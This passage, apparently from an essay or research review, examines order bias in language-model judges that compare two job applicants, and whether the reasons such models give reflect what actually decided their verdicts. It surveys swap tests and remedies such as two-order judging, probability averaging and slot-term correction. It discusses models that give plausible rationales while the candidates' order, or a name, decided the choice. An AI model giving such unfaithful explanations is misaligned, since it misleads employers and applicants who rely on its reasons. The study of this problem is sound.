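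- A third group points out that human reports are also selective and often constructed afterwards, so models are no worse. Wang replies that this is a reason for caution, since psychologists treat what people report as data to check and not as direct access to causes.
- Finally, some think that models may explain decisions in limited settings, especially when researchers combine them with formal models of the mind. Wang doesn't dispute this and asks only for evidence in each case.

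The communicative view is somewhat persuasive in hiring. A rejected applicant may want to know which merits counted, and a reply that names them gives the applicant something to contest. But an applicant who learned that the order of the CVs had decided the verdict would contest it very differently, so a rationale that omits the slot is worse even by this looser standard.

The shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings, just as models probably don't mention the slot, and Wu's human participants were worse than most of the models at noticing a switched choice. It would therefore be unfair to criticise models by comparing them with an idealised manager who knows exactly why they preferred R. But reasons as good as people's may still not explain the choice, and a model is much easier to check than a person. An employer can rerun a model with the CVs swapped in a few seconds, but can't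 make a manager forget both CVs and read them again in the opposite order.

Wang's requirement to rule out weaker systems suggests an experiment on models' verdicts. Researchers could give a second model the two CVs and the first model's verdict and ask it to write the reasons. The second model would play the part of the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study. The researchers would then change the candidates' merits one at a time and see which model's reasons better predicted changes in the first model's verdict. If the first model's reasons did no better, they would contain nothing beyond what an outsider could guess. If they did better, they would carry some information about how that model decides, even though they omit the slot.

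### How far the swap test reaches

A single pair whose verdict reliably changes with the order of the candidates is enough to refute the claim that accurate, well-argued reasons always reveal what decided the verdict. It doesn't show how often stated reasons fail in this way.

The swap test doesn't rule out that the cited merits influenced the choice. R's experience may have made the choice close enough for the slot to matter, and without that experience R might lose in both orders.

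Passing the swap test doesn't show that the reasons explain the choice either. The models Rozado tested favoured women's names, so a model could pick the same woman in both orders, cite her experience each time and still have chosen her because of her name. The swap test would miss this because it changes only the order. Even when a stable verdict does rest on merit, the model might have made up plausible reasons afterwards that name the right merit by chance.

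The rate at which models omit the slot also doesn't show how accurate their other stated reasons are. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, order is among the hardest influences to report, because nobody regards it as a plausible reason for liking something. Participants accurately reported what affected their ratings of intelligence, and models may similarly report the influence of experience and qualifications more accurately than that of order. The date labels partly fit this pattern, since two judges often mentioned the date when it could count as a merit. The swap test therefore examines stated reasons where they are probably least accurate.

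Finally, a model that did mention the order wouldn't necessarily be explaining its verdict. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, participants memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Hardly anyone gave the word pairs as a reason. When asked directly, about a third thought the pairs had affected them, but for some words far more people reported an influence than had been influenced. A model might likewise add to every reply that the order may have played a part. That would be true in general, but an employer couldn't use it to judge whether the order had affected the verdict on R and S. The admission would be informative only if it appeared more often for candidate pairs whose verdict depends on the order than for those whose verdict doesn't.

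## Correcting for order and what is left to explain

Someone who wants to reduce order effects can run each comparison in both orders and combine the results, change the prompt, train the judge, or correct its verdicts statistically. Researchers have measured how these remedies affect verdicts, accuracy and consistency, but have paid much less attention to the stated reasons. Some remedies produce verdicts without any reasons.

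### Judging both orders

The simplest remedy is to run the swap test on every pair and accept a winner only if the same candidate wins both times. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) uses this rule to mark student essays. A language model compares each pair of essays in both orders. If one essay wins both times, it scores 1 and the other scores 0. If the verdicts conflict or either is a tie, both essays score 0.5. A small neural network then turns the results of 5,000 such pairs into marks.

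The researchers tested five language models on two collections of essays. In nine of the ten combinations of model and collection, their method agreed with human markers better than two methods that score each essay alone. For GPT-4o on one collection, agreement was 0.65, compared with 0.51 for simple scoring, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mistral 7B reached 0.62 on the same collection, even though it was inconsistent on 51.4% of pairs when the order of the essays was swapped.

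The rule works well for essays because each essay is compared many times, so a tie in one pair loses little information. An employer with two finalists has only one pair, so a tie leaves the choice open.

Suppose that an employer has 100 pairs of similar applicants and that the model's flip rate is 41%, slightly below the median of 45% in Mazur's story benchmark. The table compares three ways of using the model:

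| Method | Calls to the model | Pairs with a winner | Time for a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 100 | 100 | None |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 200 | 59 | None |
| Both orders, and a person decides the other 41 | 200 | 100 | About 7 hours |

The first method picks a winner for every pair, but in 41 of them the winner would change if the order were reversed. The second method identifies those 41 pairs and leaves them undecided.

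The extra calls can be very cheap. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, comparisons of similar answers averaged 1,911 tokens, and the researchers quote a price of $0.15 per million input tokens. At that rate, 100 extra calls cost about three cents, although long CVs and more capable models would cost more. Human time is a larger expense. Graduate-level researchers took 10.4 minutes on average to compare two similar answers, so 41 pairs would take about 7 hours and all 100 about 17.

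The flip rate excludes ties, so a judge that can declare a tie would leave more than 41 pairs undecided. Some of the 59 winners may be due to chance, since a judge choosing at random would pick the same winner in both orders about half the time.

Far more pairs stay undecided when the candidates are similar. In the same study, 13 judges compared pairs in both orders. They were inconsistent on 7% to 28% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different strength, and on 25% to 57% when one model had written all the answers. These figures include sampling noise and changes between a win and a tie.

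### Randomising and averaging

Randomising which candidate comes first requires no extra calls. Over many comparisons, it gives neither side a systematic advantage, so it works well for estimating which of two chatbots is better on average. It helps much less with a single decision, because in the 41 pairs whose winner depends on the order, randomising the order means choosing the winner at random.

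Yin and colleagues argue that neither randomising the order of the candidates nor averaging the verdicts from both orders reliably corrects distorted choices. In their example, a model slightly prefers Y to X, but at temperature 0 it picks whichever candidate comes first. Randomising then gives each candidate half the wins and averaging gives them one win each, so the preference for Y disappears either way.

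Averaging probabilities across the two orders can preserve such a preference. Suppose R wins with probability 0.9 when listed first and 0.3 when listed second. At temperature 0, R wins in one order and S in the other, which the tie rule treats as a draw. But R's average probability is 0.6, so averaging favors R.

Wang and colleagues tested this method with Llama 3.1 8B, which explained its reasoning before choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. Combining the probabilities from both orders before picking an outcome gave an accuracy of 73.1% on RewardBench and 78.1% on MT-Bench, with a tie counted as half correct. Picking an outcome in each order and then combining the two outcomes gave 56.7% and 57.5%. The method makes no difference when both orders produce the same outcome, so the improvement came from pairs on which the outcomes differed.

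However, picking a winner from the averaged probabilities can create false certainty. On RewardBench, the mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting a graded preference instead gave a lower error, between 0.207 and 0.222. It would therefore be better to report a 60% preference for R than to name R the winner.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to count wins over repeated runs at temperature 1, which also averages over both orders. The resulting win rates estimate the same average probability that Wang and colleagues calculate directly. The objection is therefore much weaker against averaging probabilities, though it is correct for randomising the order of a single comparison and for averaging two nearly deterministic verdicts. Repeated sampling is useful when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

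Detecting a small preference can take many samples. The results for GPT-4o-mini's two Fair colours imply that the more popular colour won about 95% of the time when it came first and 17% when it came second. An experimenter would need roughly 70 calls, half in each order, for a 95% chance that the more popular colour won the majority.

The method is also limited because some newer models don't let users set the temperature. Yin and colleagues asked only for the winner's name, so their experiment provides no evidence about the reasons models give. They write that a higher temperature can improve the accuracy of selections, but they had no answer key for the colours and résumés they compared within each quality level. Their results show that repeated sampling can reveal a model's preference, but the model may still prefer the worse candidate.

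They also suggest that a strong preference for the first slot may mean that both candidates are good, and a strong preference for the second may mean that both are weak. The quality level at which the preference switches varies by model and by subject, so an employer would have to measure it for the model and type of job before drawing either conclusion.

### Scoring each candidate alone

A model that sees one candidate per prompt can't favour a position, but scoring candidates separately is sometimes less accurate than comparing them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified the better answer on RewardBench 90.5% of the time in pairwise comparisons and 88.0% of the time when it scored each answer separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scoring, at 79.3% compared with 74.2% for its best pairwise result. They recommend pairwise comparison for large judges and separate scoring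 for small ones.

Scoring each answer separately also produces ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 35%. Many of these ties still contain a usable preference. When the researchers weighted every possible score by its probability and compared the averages, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 72% of its tied pairs and Llama in 69%.

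Scoring each answer separately, instead of comparing the two directly, may change many winners. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the two methods agreed at most 41.5% of the time on similar answers, and between 46% and 78% of the time on answers that differed more. Some of the disagreement may come from ties. The agreement rates don't show which method is more accurate.

Scoring R and S separately also changes the reasons a model gives. The model may write a good account of each, but neither reply explains why R beat S. If R scores 8 and S scores 7, the employer can see that R scored higher, but not why experience counted for more than the certificate.

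### Changing the prompt

A simple remedy is to tell the model to ignore the order. Zheng and colleagues' template does this, but the judges that Shi and colleagues tested with the original MT-Bench prompts still changed many verdicts when the candidates were swapped, so the instruction doesn't remove the effect. To find out whether it helps at all, researchers would need to run the same comparisons without it.

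Asking for reasons before the verdict has mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in choosing between two answers on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.6% on RewardBench but rose from 85.9% to 87.3% on MT-Bench. Reasoning first also makes severe order effects more common, so a judge can become more accurate on average while depending more on order. Asking for no reasons may suit a developer who only needs win rates, but it leaves an applicant with no reasons to question.

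Longer reasoning seems to help a little. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that gpt-oss-120b, which lets users choose how much it reasons, was modestly more consistent at the highest setting than at the lowest.

Fixing the criteria in advance worked better. The researchers asked the judge to write a marking rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. They think inconsistency often arises because judges change their criteria to suit the answers they are comparing.

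Before showing the model any CVs, an employer could similarly ask it to decide how many years of experience a certificate is worth. The employer could then check whether the model's reasons use that weight. Uhlmann and Cohen found that this kind of commitment removed discrimination by people. The benefit is likely to be smaller for language models, since a 16.1% reduction would lower a 41% flip rate only to about 34%.

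Using several judges helped less. A panel of three strong models was 2% less inconsistent than its best member on similar answers, and a panel of weaker models was 4% less inconsistent. Having copies of one model debate had mixed effects. On similar answers, Qwen3 4B's inconsistency rose from 39% to 65%, while Qwen3 30B's fell from 65% to 52%.

### Training

Developers can also train a model on examples of good and bad answers so that it judges better. The same study compared such judges with the models from which their developers had started. The table shows how often each was inconsistent on similar answers:

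| Trained judge | Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | Mistral 7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| JudgeLRM 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |

Training usually helped, but every judge in the table was still less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro (25%), which had no special training as a judge. The researchers suspect that the JudgeLRM models learned biases from their training data. Using a stronger judge may give more consistent verdicts than training a small one.

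Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, design a model for choosing applicants from a list. They note that earlier researchers reduced order effects by shuffling the list several times and averaging the rankings, but that this takes a lot of computation when the list contains many long CVs. They instead change how the model processes the list.

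Language models number tokens by position, and text far from the job description may have a weaker connection to it. Du and Liu number the tokens of every CV as if it came directly after the job description. Most tokens in a CV can't draw on the other CVs, but a few special tokens for each applicant can, so the model can still compare people. They also give the CVs random ID numbers during training, which discourages the model from preferring particular labels.

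They report consistent improvements over existing methods on two real-world datasets. The approach requires access to the model's internal workings, so employers can't apply it to a commercial model they can use only online. It can reduce order effects, but it makes recommendations from the probabilities of the ID numbers and writes no text, so it gives no reasons for its choices.

### Correcting with a slot term

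Cai and colleagues estimate a slot advantage, β, for each judge and then set it to zero. They tested this method with five order-sensitive judges on three collections of chatbot answers that people had also compared. In one test, 95% of pairs appeared in the same order and the rest were reversed. Rankings that ignored order then predicted human preferences much less well, while the corrected rankings remained stable, as they did when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose only by position.

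A slot term is better than averaging probabilities for ranking many candidates because it gives log-odds that add across comparisons. Suppose that X is better than Y by 1 and Y is better than Z by 1, in log-odds, and that the slot term β is 2. Averaging the probabilities over both orders and converting back to log-odds gives 0.45 for each of these comparisons but 1.05 for X over Z. The first two sum to only 0.90, so no single set of scores fits all three numbers. Setting β to zero gives 1, 1 and 2, where the first two sum to the third.

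This helps most when each candidate appears in many comparisons. For R and S alone, the employer would have to run the pair repeatedly in both orders to estimate anything, and could then use those results directly. Cai and colleagues also stress that a judge without an order effect may still disagree systematically with people. They use a limited number of human comparisons to correct for this.

### Two verdicts and two sets of reasons

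These remedies can change which applicant wins without producing reasons for the new result. For R and S, the result is a tie under the tie rule, but neither of the model's two replies contains an argument that the applicants are equal.

If the software averages the probabilities from both orders and R is ahead with 60%, it can display the reply that favours R. But the model wrote that reply to support its verdict in one order, while the 60% also reflects the other order, in which the model favoured S. An employer who sees only the reply for R would think the model reached the final result by weighing experience against the certificate.

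Wang and colleagues suggest having the model write several sets of reasons, each for a different possible verdict. This would give an employer the case for both R and S. But the model is given the verdict before it writes each set, so it could argue fluently for a candidate it would almost never choose. The employer could find the arguments useful but would learn little from them about what caused the model's own verdict.

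When the two orders disagree, the employer can do one or more of the following:

- **Report a tie.** This is enough for ranking chatbots, where nobody relies on the reasons for one pair. For two finalists, "no stable verdict" would be more accurate, because the model may have a preference that the slot reverses.
- **Show both sets of reasons.** If one reply gives more weight to experience and the other to the certificate, the employer can see that the choice depends on what the job requires. But two persuasive replies take longer to read, and the employer may be influenced by whichever comes first.
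- **Publish the swap result beside the reasons.** For example, the software could state that R won 5 of 5 runs when listed first and 0 of 5 when listed second. Counts are better than a single swap because one changed verdict may be noise. They show how much the verdict depends on order, but they don't show which merits matter.
- **Have a person decide.** Yin and colleagues recommend combining models with human checks when the stakes are high. A person can also check references or arrange another interview.

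Human judgments aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, human judgments of the same pair in opposite orders were inconsistent 33.2% of the time when the answers were similar and 14.5% of the time when they differed more. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures combine order effects with ordinary disagreement between people.

For hiring, the best approach is probably to publish the swap counts, show both sets of reasons and let a person decide, ideally after reading the CVs but before reading the model's arguments. This matters especially because rejected applicants may have a legal right to reasons.

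The model's reasons may still be unfaithful after the order effect is removed, because it could choose R because of R's name and cite R's experience instead. To test whether R's experience affects the choice, the employer would have to change it and run both orders again.
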